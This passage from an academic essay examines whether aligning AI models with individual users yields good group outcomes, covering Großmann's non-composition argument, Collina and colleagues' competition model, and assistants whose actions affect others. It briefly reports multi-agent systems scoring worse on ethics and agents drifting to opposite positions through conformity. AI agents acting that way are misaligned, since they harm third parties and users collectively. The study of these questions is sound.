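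Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. In one of the studies he cites, researchers built organizations of several agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These organizations met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions scored worse on ethical criteria. In another, agents could push one another from their default positions to the opposite ones through conformity. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so their flaws might explain the results.

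Ana and Ben's case avoids that objection. Each assistant can do exactly what its user chooses, and both users still prefer another available outcome. The assistants might negotiate the swap for them, but somebody would have to enforce it. The case shows that aligning assistants with individuals can produce an outcome that everyone in the group likes less than another. Studies of groups of agents are more useful than the theorem for finding out how often this happens.

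### Competition among providers

Companies that provide AI systems have their own goals, so they might not align their systems with individual users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition could make them do so in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. In their model, each provider first commits to a way of conversing with users. Each user then picks a provider, asks questions and takes an action, such as prescribing a drug. Providers may care which action users take, as a drug company would.

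Personalization can provably protect users under a condition called weak market alignment. Each provider's interests must divide into separate interests in what each user does, and each user's goals must be a weighted mix, with no negative weights, of what the providers want from that user. The condition only has to hold approximately, and only for some of the providers. In every equilibrium, each user then does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that used only the information those providers have in common.

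The proof assumes that Ana is doing badly. Any of these providers could win her over by offering her the ideal service, without changing anything for Ben. Because her goals are a mix of what the providers want from her, at least one of them would gain by making the offer. An outcome in which Ana does badly is therefore not an equilibrium.

One of their examples, given here with some numbers filled in, shows what can go wrong if providers have to treat all users alike. Two providers know which of 20 options is correct. Ana and Ben each get a payoff of 1 for picking it, 0 for picking a wrong one and 0.1 for not picking at all. The first provider gets ⅓ if Ana picks correctly and ⅔ if Ben doesn't pick. The second gets ⅓ if Ben picks correctly and ⅔ if Ana doesn't pick.

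If both providers say nothing, a guess is worth only 0.05 on average, so neither user picks, and each provider gets ⅔. A provider that told both users the answer would get only ⅓, so the silence is stable. If providers can tell each user something different, the first will tell Ana the answer and the second will tell Ben. Both users then get 1. The providers are worse off than when both were silent, but neither can gain by going silent again.

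Collina and colleagues tested their condition on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixes of the models' preferences came close to each group's, and closer when there were more models, although some groups were harder to match. This supports the condition for the kinds of opinions that surveys measure, but it doesn't show how companies behave.

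The most important assumption for the question of externalities is that a user's payoff, *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*), depends only on the user's own action *a*ᵢ and the state of the world *y*, not on what other users do. Sen's conflict therefore cannot arise among users in this model, although a provider's payoff can depend on everyone's actions. The assumption is reasonable for studying whether companies will exploit their customers, but it means the theorem can't show whether well-served customers will harm each other.

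If users do affect each other, competition can make things worse. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, and employers offer 500 interviews to applications picked at random. If each person's assistant sends 10 applications, each person can expect half an interview. If one assistant sent 100 while the rest sent 10, its user could expect almost five interviews. If all of them send 100, everyone is back to half an interview, and employers have 100,000 applications to read instead of 10,000. Everyone might be better off with assistants that stopped at 10, but a company that sold such an assistant would lose customers to a company whose assistant sent more.

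Nobody in this example has a nosy preference. Großmann describes the same danger for public institutions. People could always submit hundreds of comments or applications, but the time and cost kept most of them from doing it, and AI removes much of that protection.

### Assistants that filter and assistants that act

An assistant that sends job applications affects other people far more directly than one that chooses what its user reads. The reading assistant is the most like a user-chosen feed, and it can nearly meet the three assumptions that made free choice efficient: private preferences, free combination and separate control. Other tasks break free combination, separate control or both, even if every user's preferences are private.

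| What Ana's assistant does | Whose situation it changes directly | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filters her reading | Ana's | None, if it learns only from her |
| Posts for her | Ana's and her readers' | Separate control |
| Buys the last seat on a flight | Ana's and the next customer's | Free combination |
| Negotiates a price with Ben | Ana's and Ben's | Free combination and separate control |

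Even filtering can affect other people indirectly, through what Ana writes after reading or, as Wojtowicz and colleagues found for shared models, through the data she contributes. But those effects depend on a further step, and the measured effects of feeds on behaviour were mostly small. When Ana's assistant publishes a post or buys the last seat, it affects other people immediately, without a further step.

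Negotiation is the case least like Sen's example of the pink walls, because the price is in neither person's sphere, although each has the right to refuse the deal. Suppose Ana would sell her bicycle for anything above 100, and Ben would pay up to 160. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, but whatever Ana gains from a higher price, Ben loses. If Ana's assistant won't accept less than 150 and Ben's won't offer more than 110, there is no sale, and they miss out on a combined gain of 60. Kolt suggests that one company might run both agents. The company could have them settle on 130, but each agent would then give up money it might have won for its user.

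An assistant also needs information before it can act. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes users who connect their inboxes, calendars and financial accounts to AI agents and let the agents book travel or choose insurance. An agent that can read its user's inbox can infer the user's income from, for example, a quarterly portfolio email. It can also read messages from friends and colleagues, who may never have agreed to that. They are like the cousin whose friend hires an outside company to arrange a feed, except that the agent may also use what it learns when it deals with other people.

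Sen hoped that people would respect each other's choices. That respect would help with an assistant that only answers questions or filters reading, but it would not reduce the number of job applications. A limit on applications would reduce the number, but only if it applied to every assistant, since each user would have a reason to turn it off.
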